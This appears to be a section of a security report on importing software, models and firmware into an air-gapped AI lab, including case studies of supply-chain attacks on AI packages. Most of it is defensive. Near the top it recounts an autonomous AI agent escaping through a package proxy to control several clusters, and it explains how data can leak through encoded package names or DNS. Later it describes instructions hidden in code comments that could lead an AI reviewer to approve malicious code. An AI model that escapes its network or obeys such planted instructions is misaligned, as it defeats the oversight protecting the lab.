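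### Why a live package proxy is not an air gap

Many companies restrict their servers to a package proxy, which fetches packages from the internet on request and keeps copies. This is convenient and safer than open access, but TrueFoundry, which sells AI deployment software, points out that a network with a list of permitted outside addresses still has a connection to the outside.

The proxy sends information outward with every request it can't answer from its own copies. Malicious code inside the network could request packages that don't exist and encode stolen data in their names. A name of 100 letters and digits can carry about 64 bytes, and piwheels found real package names as long as 188 characters. At 64 bytes each, about 155 requests could carry the ten-kilobyte description of a training method from the earlier example, fewer than one full installation of vLLM might generate. A list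 of approved names would block this method, but malicious code could still leak data, more slowly, through the choice and timing of approved requests.

Attackers can use a connected package proxy to reach the internet. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* describes an intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent escaped through such a proxy. The agent went from running code in one container to controlling several clusters in under thirteen hours. Sonatype sells software for air-gapped sites, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but the weakness follows from the proxy's design. An internal mirror doesn't provide this route because it never connects to anything outside the network.

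### Common failures

Imported software can pass every security check and still fail to install, most simply because it was built for the wrong platform. An engineer with an ARM laptop may download ARM packages for a cluster with x86 processors, and the installer will reject them. Python's standard installer, pip, can download packages for another platform, but it still selects conditional dependencies based on the machine it is running on. On a Mac, it may therefore fetch the Linux version of PyTorch without the Nvidia libraries that PyTorch requires only on Linux.

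Missing transitive dependencies cause longer delays, because the fix has to wait for the next transfer. They often come from optional features. The main package installs correctly, but the function the researcher wanted needs another package that nobody downloaded. If the example cluster's 300 researchers made 60 requests a week and one in ten was incomplete, six requests a week would each be delayed by seven days.

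Some packages come as source code, and their build scripts download more files during installation. Triton's script, for instance, has long downloaded a prebuilt copy of the compiler software it depends on. Copying Triton's source and its listed Python dependencies would miss that file. The engineer has to find the download in the script, import the file separately and point the script to the local copy. It is usually easier to build the package outside the isolated network and bring in the finished wheel.

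Some tools install normally but try to contact a server when they start. OpenAI's tiktoken library, which splits text into tokens, downloads its vocabulary the first time someone uses it. According to the software vendor VIDIZMO, such a program gets no reply on an air-gapped network, not even a refusal, so it may hang until it times out. A researcher can mistake this for a slow machine. The fix is to import the missing file and turn on the tool's offline mode, if it has one.

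The disconnected trial installation recommended earlier would catch most of these faults if engineers ran it on the staging side, before the transfer. For this, the lab would need at least one server outside the gap of the same type as the cluster's, with the same accelerators.

### The example cluster's weekly import

Most of an AI lab's imports by size would be models. In the illustrative week below, the lab imports a 4 GB package set that includes vLLM and PyTorch, 60 package requests at 100 MB each, 5 GB of source code, documentation and operating-system updates, and five container images of 15 GB each. It also imports two models, one of 10 GB and one of 400 GB, which are the ends of the range given by tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog.

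| Import | Size | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and updates | 15 GB | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Container images | 75 GB | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Open-weight models | 410 GB | 9.1 hours | 55 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Total | 500 GB | 11.1 hours | 1.1 hours | 6.7 minutes |

These times assume that the link runs at full speed. Sending everything twice over a diode would double them. Commercial equipment is fast enough. For example, Owl Cyber Defense sells a one-way device with inputs of up to 1 Gb/s and outputs of up to 10 Gb/s. A portable drive that writes 500 MB a second would take 17 minutes to fill and another 17 to read. CDs would be impractical because the week's import would need more than 700 of them.

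Inspecting the software would probably take longer than transferring it. A scanner that reads 100 MB a second needs 1.4 hours for 500 GB, and three scanners working one after another need more than four hours. Unpacking the containers and reviewing suspicious files would take additional time. A complete copy of PyPI at its 2024 size would take 47 hours to transfer over a 1 Gb/s link and more than two days to scan once.

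Copying software to servers inside the cluster could also be slow. If all 4,096 servers fetched one 15 GB container from the mirror, the transfers would total 61 TB and take nearly 14 hours over a single 10 Gb/s connection. The lab would need several copies of the mirror, or servers that pass the files on to one another, to distribute a new container quickly.

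## Getting permission to run imported software

Researchers may still need permission to run a package after it reaches the internal mirror. On a US classified network, an official must first accept the risk of running it, and this approval can take much longer than copying and scanning the files. A private air-gapped lab wouldn't have to follow these rules, but they show how large isolated organisations decide what to run and how far their software can fall behind as a result.

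### The authority to operate

US agencies follow NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework. A team prepares, then rates the system by the harm a breach would do. It selects security controls (safeguards such as limits on who may install software) from NIST's catalogue and puts them in place. An assessor checks the controls, an official decides whether to authorise the system, and the team then monitors it.

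The authorising official, a senior person accountable for the risk, reads the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the official signs an authority to operate (ATO), commonly valid for up to three years. The process often takes months, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026).

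An ATO covers a whole system, such as a cluster and its software. If a machine-learning team wants one new library on a cluster that already has an ATO, it has to request a change. The forms vary, but the team would typically submit:

- the library's name, version, source and licence, and the reason for wanting it
- a hash of each file and a list of every transitive dependency
- scan results, with an explanation for each known flaw that the team can't fix
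- an analysis of how the library affects security, such as whether it needs special privileges or opens network connections
- an updated inventory of the system's software

The site's security manager can usually approve a small change, but a change that alters the overall risk goes back to the authorising official. It isn't always clear which route applies. A new version of vLLM, for example, may bring in a new PyTorch, a new CUDA and a rewritten core component, even though it looks like a routine upgrade.

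A continuous ATO avoids most of these requests because the official approves the way a team produces and checks software, so the team can release updates without asking again. Under conditions the Pentagon set in 2022, the team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and follow an approved design for DevSecOps, which combines development, security testing and operation in one largely automated process. An isolated site would need staff inside the air gap to monitor the controls and respond to attacks, and it would still have to wait for each update to cross the gap.

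### How a container gets into Iron Bank

Platform One, a US Air Force software programme, tries to spare other teams from vetting the same software repeatedly. It runs Iron Bank, a collection of hardened containers, meaning ones that contributors have configured and checked against Pentagon security rules. The containers come with evidence that an authorising official can use, but not with an authorisation to operate (ATO), so each organisation must still decide whether to accept the risk. Iron Bank is open to the public, so a private lab could use it too. It also accepts contributions from outside the Defense Department, but not software that the government owns.

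A contributor fills in an onboarding form and receives a code repository. Iron Bank's *Getting Started* requires the repository to include a licence, instructions and a Dockerfile (the script that builds the container), among other things. The container must start from an existing Iron Bank image (a stored container) and must not run with full administrator rights unless the contributor can justify it. A file called the hardening manifest lists the outside files the build needs, with a checksum for each.

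Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline* describes the automated steps that follow. The system downloads the listed files, compares their checksums and builds the container in an environment that blocks general internet access. The build can still fetch Python packages through a proxy for PyPI, so it is not strictly air-gapped. The system also produces a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything in the container.

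Anchore and Twistlock then scan the result for known vulnerabilities, ClamAV scans it for malware, and OpenSCAP compares its settings with Pentagon rules. The findings go into a tracking database. The contributor fixes what they can and writes a justification for the rest, for example that the container never uses the faulty function. Iron Bank's staff review the work and the justifications. Once they merge the project into its main branch, the system signs and publishes the container.

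Iron Bank gives a detailed government review to containers in Big Bang, Platform One's standard set of tools for running other software. Other containers can appear in Iron Bank without a review of every finding, and may be labeled "Unverified".

Iron Bank rescans its containers every 12 hours, and its *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets the deadlines below for new findings. Deadlines in the last column run from the day a flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs.

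| Severity | Justify within | Fix within | Findings tolerated | CVE age tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 | 3 months |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 | 6 months |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No limit stated | No limit stated |

Justifying findings one by one can take a lot of work for little benefit. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, a public issue from 2025, lists 33 new findings in a PyTorch container, with only 13 different identifiers. Thirty of the findings come from ten flaws in binutils, a set of tools for building programs, because two scanners reported each flaw and one of them counted it in two packages. All 33 are low or medium severity, and none is in PyTorch's own code.

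If the example cluster's five weekly containers each produced 33 findings and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each finding, the reviews would take 27.5 hours a week. Merging findings with the same identifier would reduce that to about 11 hours.

Scanners also disagree about how severe a flaw is. In Iron Bank's *chore(findings): nextgen-federal/mistk/mistk-python-cuda*, an issue from 2024, Twistlock rated a flaw in the C standard library critical, while Anchore rated it high. Under the current criteria, the contributor would have 15 days to fix the flaw if it were rated critical and 35 days if it were rated high.

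Each container also receives a risk score. Iron Bank's *Overall Risk Assessment* weights open vulnerabilities at 90, successful runs of the build system at 5 and use of an automatic update tool at 5. None of these directly measures whether the software works on an accelerator.

A user reported in Iron Bank's *Triton pod doesn't connect to GPU properly* that a Triton Inference Server container failed as soon as the program tried to start CUDA. Triton Inference Server is an Nvidia program for running models and is unrelated to the Triton language. One driver library in the container was about 162 KB instead of the expected 29 MB or so, and another seemed to be missing. Running the finished container on a test machine with a GPU could catch such a fault, but Iron Bank makes functional tests optional.

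Iron Bank also has a Verified Publisher mode, in which it scans an approved vendor's own image instead of rebuilding it. This removes one source of errors, but users have to trust the vendor's build. It could also deliver newer software if the vendor updates its images quickly. The latest container in NVIDIA's *CUDA Deep Learning*, for instance, has a November 2026 version number and includes CUDA 13.5.

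Iron Bank also retires containers. Under its *End of Life and Archive Policy*, a container reaches end of life when its upstream project stops supporting that version, when nobody has updated it for six months, or when nobody has used it for six months. Staff then open a ticket and archive the project if nobody responds within 60 days. A project whose builds keep failing becomes inactive after 90 days and abandoned after 180, and staff archive it 14 days later.

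Once a container reaches end of life, contributors no longer have to justify findings in it, so an isolated site that still runs it would have to assess new flaws itself. The policy also fits AI software poorly. Each vLLM feature version loses support after about 18 days, so under a strict reading, nearly every version would reach end of life within weeks.

### How far behind the AI containers were

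Iron Bank tells contributors to submit each update no later than the day of its public release. Its public issues show that several AI containers missed this deadline by a wide margin. The issues have no dates, but archived copies show which versions Iron Bank was still tracking in autumn 2025.

The PyTorch container with 33 findings was at version 2.6.0 on 8 November 2025. PyTorch had released version 2.7.1 on 4 June and 2.7.0 some weeks before that, so the container was more than 157 days behind. Version 2.8 had also been out since at least 21 August, when PyTorch told users there would be no 2.8.1.

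Iron Bank's issue for the CUDA build of the same container has the tag 2.6.0-12.6, meaning PyTorch 2.6.0 with CUDA 12.6. The archived copy from 5 November 2025 lists 12 new findings but, unlike the other PyTorch issue, has no end-of-life warning.

A third container combines PyTorch with RAPIDS, Nvidia's libraries for processing data on GPUs. The tag in Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/rapids/rapids-pytorch* is 25.4.0-2.6.0-12.6, which appears to mean RAPIDS 25.04, PyTorch 2.6.0 and CUDA 12.6. Nvidia numbers RAPIDS by year and month, so the container can't be older than April 2025. Nvidia normally releases a new version every two months, so the container was probably three versions behind by 3 November, when the issue was already open. The container's only new finding was a critical breach of a configuration rule.

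The longest delay was in a notebook container, which lets researchers write and run code in a browser. One of its layers was JupyterLab 4.0.11 with CUDA 12.3, a version that Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/jupyter/jupyterlab-gpu* already had in May 2024. In September 2025, Iron Bank's *chore(findings): aiml/jupyter/jupyter_gpu_codeserver_proxy* still listed that layer, now marked as end of life, in a container with 443 new findings. One finding was a 2023 flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting.

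| Container | Version still tracked | Newer version already out | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.6.0 on 8 November 2025 | PyTorch 2.7.1, 4 June 2025 | 157 days |
| PyTorch with CUDA | 2.6.0 on 5 November 2025 | PyTorch 2.7.1, 4 June 2025 | 154 days |
| RAPIDS with PyTorch | PyTorch 2.6.0 on 3 November 2025 | PyTorch 2.7.1, 4 June 2025 | 152 days |
| GPU notebook | CUDA 12.3 in September 2025 | CUDA 12.4, March 2024 | About 18 months |

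This is a small sample from one autumn. Iron Bank may have had newer versions under other tags, and it may have updated the containers since. The figures don't show that security reviews caused the delays. The first PyTorch container included Python 3.12.12, which came out in October 2025, so someone had rebuilt it within the previous month without moving to a newer PyTorch. Perhaps nobody had submitted the newer version, or users depended on the old one.

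Staying on an old version becomes harder when a serious flaw appears. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a PyTorch flaw published on 27 January 2026. A malicious weight file could corrupt memory and possibly run an attacker's code, even when opened in a mode meant to be safe. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. If Iron Bank's scanners rated it as high, maintainers of a container still at 2.6.0 would have had 35 days to move up four feature versions or backport the fix.

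### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US officials have long complained about slow approvals, and the Pentagon began two reforms in 2025. Under Software Fast Track, announced that spring, vendors would supply bills of materials and independent security assessments, and automated tools would help officials review them. In September the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its existing risk management process. The new process has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring than the old process.

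The Army's Project Gatekeeper launched on 23 October 2026. Vendors with a Defense Department access card can test their code against Army standards before they have a contract. The Army plans to admit others and to add frontier AI models to help rank the problems found. Mitchell reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get approval within minutes. That could help companies that sell software to the Army, but PyTorch has no single vendor with a reason to submit it. Teams that want a new open-source library might have to submit it themselves.

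In June 2026 the Navy made a platform called Orion the only authorised environment for work with GitLab or Atlassian tools, according to Smith (2026), in *Navy Designates Orion DevSecOps Platform, C-SCRM Capability as Enterprise IT Services*. If officials accept Orion's evidence, teams could avoid separate approval for their own development systems. But a single platform could also delay every team when it lacks a tool that AI developers need.

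Two government-wide measures matter less for getting software approved. In January 2026 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-05, which ended a requirement for agencies to collect a standard statement of secure development practices from software suppliers. Open-source software that agencies downloaded directly was already exempt, so the change does little for PyTorch. Section 6603 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 applies the intelligence agencies' AI policies to the use of publicly available models in classified settings. It does not address how quickly officials approve the software used with those models.

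No published figures appear to compare approval times before and after any of these reforms. It was too early for Gatekeeper, which had been running for three days when Mitchell wrote, but Software Fast Track has had more than a year. Without such figures, nobody outside the department can tell whether approvals have become faster or the work has only moved to vendors and testing teams.

The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) advises the military to "use automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents". An AI lab could apply this by letting a package update go ahead once it has passed a clean rebuild, a scan and a short training test. The same report warns that traditional design and code reviews may provide little evidence that an AI model is safe or reliable. A model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so a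 reviewer can't judge it by reading its code, and scanning an imported model's container would reveal little about the model itself.

### What a private lab could do differently

A private lab whose own security chief accredits it could adopt the useful parts of this system without the three-year ATO or the Pentagon's forms. The draft SL5 standard allows only tested and signed code in weight enclaves. It applies CM-7(5), a NIST control that requires blocking every program not on an approved list. Researchers can experiment more freely on the outer SL5 Network.

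This division would let a researcher try a new library soon after it arrived, using test data and a small model that isn't sensitive. If the library proved useful for a real training run, engineers would build it from source, run the lab's tests and sign the result. Machines in the enclave would run only software with that signature. The lab would reserve its slowest checks for the small share of packages that handle valuable weights.

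A malicious package on the less restricted outer network couldn't read the weights directly, but it could read the lab's research methods and alter experimental results or the source code that engineers later sign for the enclave. The lab should therefore rebuild software for the enclave on machines that researchers don't use, and keep the signing key away from the people who write the training code.

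A company also has a conflict of interest that a government official mostly avoids. If a security check delays a training run, the company loses money and may fall behind its rivals, and its own managers can waive the check. The security chief therefore needs the power to refuse a package over research managers' objections. The lab should log every exception and the time from each request to its decision, so it can tell whether approvals are slow because of careful testing or because requests are waiting in a queue.

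## Checking imported packages for malicious code

The scanners that support a government approval look for flaws already catalogued, so they often miss code that an attacker has secretly added to a package and nobody else has discovered yet. Hiding malicious code in software that the victim will later install is called a software supply-chain attack. An air-gapped lab runs this risk with every import, although most of the malware in recent attacks on AI software would have failed on an isolated network.

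### How attackers get into trusted software

An attacker who steals a maintainer's password or access token can publish a new version under the project's own name. Everyone who installs the latest version then gets the attacker's code. An attacker can also publish a separate package with a similar name, or with the same name on a different index. Other attackers tamper with the build system, the machines that turn source code into packages. The malicious code is then absent from the public source code, so reviewers who read it find nothing.

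Infiltrating a project takes much longer. XZ Utils is a compression program that most Linux distributions include. According to Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, one contributor gained a maintainer's privileges over three years and then added a backdoor, a hidden way past the normal access controls. Automated security tools missed the backdoor. Someone found it in March 2024, 34 days after the first affected release, while investigating unusually heavy processor use.

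PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of the malware on it arrives as new packages that nobody has a reason to trust. A selective internal mirror keeps out nearly all of these packages. It protects much less against malicious code in a popular package the lab already uses.

### Attacks on AI software since 2022

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, anyone who used pip to install a nightly test build of PyTorch on Linux also got malware. The build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker had registered the same name on PyPI, and pip gave PyPI's copy priority. PyTorch (2022) found that the malware collected login keys, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers normally use to find internet addresses.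 PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

If an outsider learned the name of an isolated lab's internal library and registered that name on PyPI, the lab's staging machine might download the outsider's version. The import tool should therefore record which index each package must come from.

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a library for computer-vision models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first tampered with a cache of files used by the project's build system, which built and published two infected versions. For the other two, the attacker used an old access token that the maintainers had never revoked. The first version was available for about 12 hours and the second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). When a user created a model, the added code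 downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a March 2026 campaign against several software projects to Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build software. The attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March, then packages on npm, the main JavaScript index. Through Trivy they also got access to LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' AI models. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords.

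PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM files in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the files were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI ran the server, so its figure is probably more accurate. Three days later the attackers compromised Telnyx, a library for telephone services, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

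A bug in the LiteLLM malware helped people find it. One version installed a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory. A user traced the crash to LiteLLM, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Without the bug, the malware might have remained available longer.

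In May another campaign put malware in more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the client library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM, which wasn't affected this time, reports that the malware ran when a program imported the library. An isolated lab that used vLLM would have to bring in similar client libraries.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March, but an attacker got past it in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally published on 27 May. Staff removed the key from public view but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter an internal tool and found a token that gave full control of LiteLLM's code repositories.

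LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release a version, so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release on 21 October and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the first token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

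The infected LiteLLM package was available on PyPI for up to 1 hour and 43 minutes, and infected containers were available for almost an hour longer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

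| Case | Entry route | Time available | Likely effect behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Same name on PyPI | Up to 5 days | No theft |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Three-year infiltration | 34 days | A way in for someone already on the network |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build cache, then an old token | 1 to 12 hours per version | No mining |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Access gained through Trivy | 2 hours 32 minutes | No theft, but machines might crash |
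| Telnyx, March 2026 | Same campaign | 3 hours 42 minutes | No theft |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key, then the release system | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | No theft |

### What malware could do behind an air gap

Most of these attackers wanted credentials, which are useless to them if they can't get them off the network. The malicious Ultralytics code needed a connection even to download its mining program. Isolation prevents these attacks only if it is complete. Many networks that block web traffic still answer DNS queries, which the torchtriton malware used to send out its data. Malware could also hide stolen data in a log that staff later send to a vendor.

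The staging machine is a more likely victim because it is connected to the internet. Installing the March version of LiteLLM there would have exposed every credential on the machine. Even downloading a package can be risky, because pip may run part of a source package's build script to find its dependencies. This is another reason to do trial installations on a disconnected machine. The lab should also use that machine for builds and wipe it afterwards. It should keep the key that signs the hash lists off the staging machine, since a thief with that key could approve altered files.

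Some malware works without a network connection. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, damaging many of them, while operators saw normal readings. It did this only where it found the specific equipment it was designed to attack, so a test on an ordinary computer would have missed it.

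Destructive code could delete checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model, but staff would notice quickly and could restore a backup. Slightly wrong arithmetic would be harder to recognise. If a library occasionally rounded numbers badly, training might go a little worse than expected, and researchers might blame their own method. Malicious code could also slow training. A 1% slowdown would waste about 2.9 million accelerator-hours a year on the example cluster, as much as shutting it down for three and a half days.

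None of the attacks on AI packages described above seems to have aimed at sabotage. This is only weak evidence that nobody attempts sabotage, because thieves who infect thousands of machines are much easier to discover than a state that targets one lab. Heavy processor use exposed the XZ backdoor, and a memory fault helped expose the LiteLLM malware. A careful saboteur would try to avoid such symptoms.

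The lab can look for sabotage by running the same short training job with the old and new versions of a package, then comparing speed, memory use and results. Legitimate updates also change rounding, so engineers would have to explain small differences before accepting them. The test would miss code that activates only on thousands of accelerators or after a certain date.

### Pinning files and waiting before adoption

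With hash pinning, the installer accepts only files whose hashes are on an approved list. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took whatever version was latest. LiteLLM's official container was unaffected because its developers had pinned their dependencies. Pinning dependencies did not protect anyone who downloaded the new container in October, because the malware was in LiteLLM itself.

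Pinning a package by version number is less secure than pinning it by hash. The Trivy attackers moved existing version labels to point to malicious code, and projects that had pinned only a label received it. PyPI warns that "pip freeze" records package versions without hashes. If a file was already malicious when someone approved it, pinning keeps the malicious file in use.

PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, and gives three days as an example. That would have been long enough to avoid the Ultralytics and Telnyx attacks and both LiteLLM attacks. A week would be safer, because a copy of torchtriton from 25 December would have passed a three-day wait two days before PyTorch learned of the attack. A month would not have been long enough to avoid the XZ Utils attack.

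With one transfer a week and a seven-day wait, new releases would be 10.5 days old on average when they reached the example cluster, not counting time for checks. The wait would also delay security fixes, so the lab would need a faster route for those. Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. It offers little protection against code that activates only on one lab's cluster, because other users would see nothing wrong.

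Weekly transfers reduce the risk from short attacks. If the staging machine downloads updates at one random moment each week, the chance of downloading during the LiteLLM attack in March, which lasted 2.5 hours, is about 1.5%. For the malicious Ultralytics version, which was available for 12 hours, it is about 7%. But if the lab does import a malicious file, the internal mirror will keep it after PyPI has removed the original. Someone outside the air gap must therefore compare past imports with new security warnings and send in a list of files to remove, without waiting for the next scheduled transfer.

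A software bill of materials makes recalling a bad package much faster because it shows which containers include the package, even as a transitive dependency. It won't reveal the attack itself. Just Security points out that XZ Utils would have looked like a normal component. Bills of materials also don't have to record who controls a project. In 2025 researchers raised concerns about easyjson, a widely used library linked to engineers at the Russian company VK, although they found nothing malicious in it.

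US policy recently made bills of materials optional, according to Just Security. An isolated lab should still produce its own when it builds or imports a container, since it can't rely on every supplier to provide one.

### Rebuilding packages and checking their origin

The lab can avoid malware that attackers add during the build or upload by compiling packages from source. OSV (2024) confirms that the malicious Ultralytics code was not in the project's public repository. LiteLLM says that people who installed from its repository in March were safe. Compiling from source would probably also have avoided the malware in October, when the attacker made the release system fetch code from a different repository.

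Rebuilding packages from source doesn't help when the source is malicious. Linux distributions that compiled the affected version of XZ Utils built the backdoor into their own packages. According to PyPI, the backdoor's author hid the malicious code in a binary archive, which neither people nor tools could easily review. PyPI advises projects to refuse such files. A lab could flag every binary file that appears in a new release, but AI packages include many legitimate ones.

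The lab's compilers also come from outside, and an infected compiler could add malicious code to everything it builds. Reproducible builds offer a partial check, in which two teams compile the same source on separate machines and compare the results byte by byte. If one machine has been tampered with, the files should differ. The method fails when both teams use the same infected compiler. It also takes work to set up, because timestamps, file order and compiler versions can all change the output even when nothing has been tampered with. The lab can't check closed vendor drivers this way because it doesn't have their source code.

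A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and automated process produced a file. PyPI publishes these records for projects that use its Trusted Publishing system, which replaces permanent access tokens with short-lived ones. The last two malicious versions of Ultralytics had no record, so a tool that required one could have rejected them. The first two had valid records because the project's own system had built them. Those records still helped investigators see that the attacker had tampered with the source or the build.

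The October attack on LiteLLM exposed the same limit. The company acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so a lab that checked the signature would have accepted the file. Outside users also could not see that LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule that week.

### Inspecting the code

AI models could read far more imported code than human reviewers can. Callum McMahon, the user who traced the LiteLLM crash in March, used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm that the package was malicious, and Willison (2026) notes that Claude also suggested where to report it. But McMahon already suspected LiteLLM. Finding one malicious change among the thousands in a new PyTorch release, with no crash to start from, is harder.

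A lab's models would also find many ordinary flaws. Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, reported 6,202 serious ones in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 it had disclosed 502 of these to maintainers, and 75 had patches, according to CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can't easily solve*. An attacker can disguise a backdoor as an honest mistake, so staff couldn't safely ignore the unpatched ones. They would have to start with code that handles model weights or runs with special privileges.

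Attackers can also target the reviewing model. A comment in a source file might contain instructions that lead the model to approve the code. The lab can limit the damage by not letting the model release files and by having several different models review the code. Neither measure guarantees that a model will detect a well-hidden attack.

Thiergart and colleagues warn about inputs designed to mislead AI code reviewers. Their draft applies AC-4, a NIST control on information flow, to the staging area, and anything that fails screening there goes into quarantine. The screening covers every kind of data that a model might take as input, including configuration files and images as well as code, regardless of how the lab intends to use it. Training data and infrastructure code get the strictest checks.

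Staging protects the cluster only as well as the screening detects malicious code. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that detecting adversarial content "remains an open research problem" and that the best current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Their draft requires labs to invest in detection research but doesn't assume that it will succeed. A lab that follows the draft would still need to limit what imported code can do inside the cluster, which is a further reason to try new packages outside the weight enclave.

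### Imported models

On 30 July 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on open-source software for civilian agencies. According to Paubox, an email security company, the guidance tells agencies to judge whether a project is trustworthy before approving it and to track the components they use. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are harder to examine than software.

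CISA advises agencies to evaluate open-weight models differently than open-source software, because the licences don't require developers to disclose enough to establish trust. A developer can release the weights without the training data or the code that produced them. The lab then can't rebuild the model and compare it with the released version, as it could with a software package.

If researchers use an imported model to write training examples or grade answers, the lab's own model could learn a harmful tendency from it, and an air gap does little to prevent this. Researchers could keep imported models' output out of the training data by using those models only for comparison tests. If they need an imported model for training, they could have a second model from a different developer grade a sample of the same answers and investigate any disagreements.

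## Running closed drivers and firmware without the vendor's online services

Much of the code that connects PyTorch to an Nvidia chip is closed, so engineers can't read or rebuild it as they could an open-source package. They also can't replace the firmware on any Nvidia or AMD accelerator now on sale. An air-gapped lab has to use these files as the manufacturer supplies them and find local substitutes for the online services that go with them.

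### What is open and what is closed

Nvidia's Linux driver has two main parts. Kernel modules run inside the operating system and control access to the hardware. The user-space driver runs alongside each program and turns its requests into work for the accelerator. Nvidia began publishing the source code of its kernel modules in 2022, but the user-space driver remains closed. According to Nvidia's driver documentation, the user-space components are identical whether a customer installs the open kernel modules or the older closed ones. Blackwell and later chips work only with the open modules.

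The open modules also contain less of the control code than one might expect. In *Open Source?*, cypherpunks2 (2025), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, explains that Nvidia moved low-level management of the chip into closed firmware, which runs on a small processor on the accelerator called the GSP. Even Nouveau, an open driver that volunteers wrote without Nvidia's code, now uses this firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* puts the files for three generations of graphics cards at 62 MB, and AMD's firmware for all its GPUs at 80 MB.

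AMD's software is more open. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and it publishes the source code of most of ROCm.

| Component | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Open | Open |
| User-space driver and runtime | Closed | Mostly open |
| Maths libraries | cuBLAS and cuDNN closed | Mostly open |
| Communication library | NCCL open | RCCL open |
| Accelerator firmware | Closed | Closed |
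| Network card firmware | Closed | Usually closed, depends on the card |
| Switch software | Linux with closed parts | Depends on the switch |
| Management controllers | Often open code in a closed build | Depends on the server maker |

If cuBLAS gives wrong results for one matrix shape, the lab's engineers can write their own kernel for that case or go back to an older version, but they can't correct the library. They also can't recompile it for a new operating system or search its source for a backdoor. They could do all three with AMD's open-source equivalent. With either vendor, they would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix a fault in the firmware.

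### Why the lab can't write its own firmware

The SL5 draft would make this dependence permanent. As Thiergart and colleagues apply control SI-7(10), accelerators in a weight enclave accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and each chip checks the signature using built-in keys. Even an intruder with full control of the server couldn't install other firmware. The rule makes sense because the firmware enforces the chip's other protections, such as keeping the server's processor out of the accelerator's memory.

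But the same rule means the chip would reject a fix from the lab's own engineers, even if they had the source code and found the bug. The draft's advice to develop custom versions of critical components would therefore work for accelerator firmware only if the manufacturer agreed to sign the lab's version.

Control SI-7(15) goes further and requires accelerators to check a signature on all code they run, including each kernel. If only the manufacturer could sign kernels, the lab would have to send every new one out through the air gap. The chip therefore needs to accept a second key, held by the lab, for signing kernels.

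The rule also depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret. In 2022 thieves stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and other attackers used them to sign Windows malware. Those certificates weren't for accelerator firmware, but a state might put much more effort into stealing the firmware key.

### Updating a driver offline

The lab first has to choose a driver branch, a series of releases that receives fixes for a set period. Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three kinds. New feature branches appear about every quarter and are for early adopters. Production branches get quarterly fixes for one year. Long-term support branches get them for three years, though Nvidia promises only "reasonable effort". The dates below come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run tracker.

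| Branch | Kind | First Linux release | Security fixes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2023 | June 2026 |
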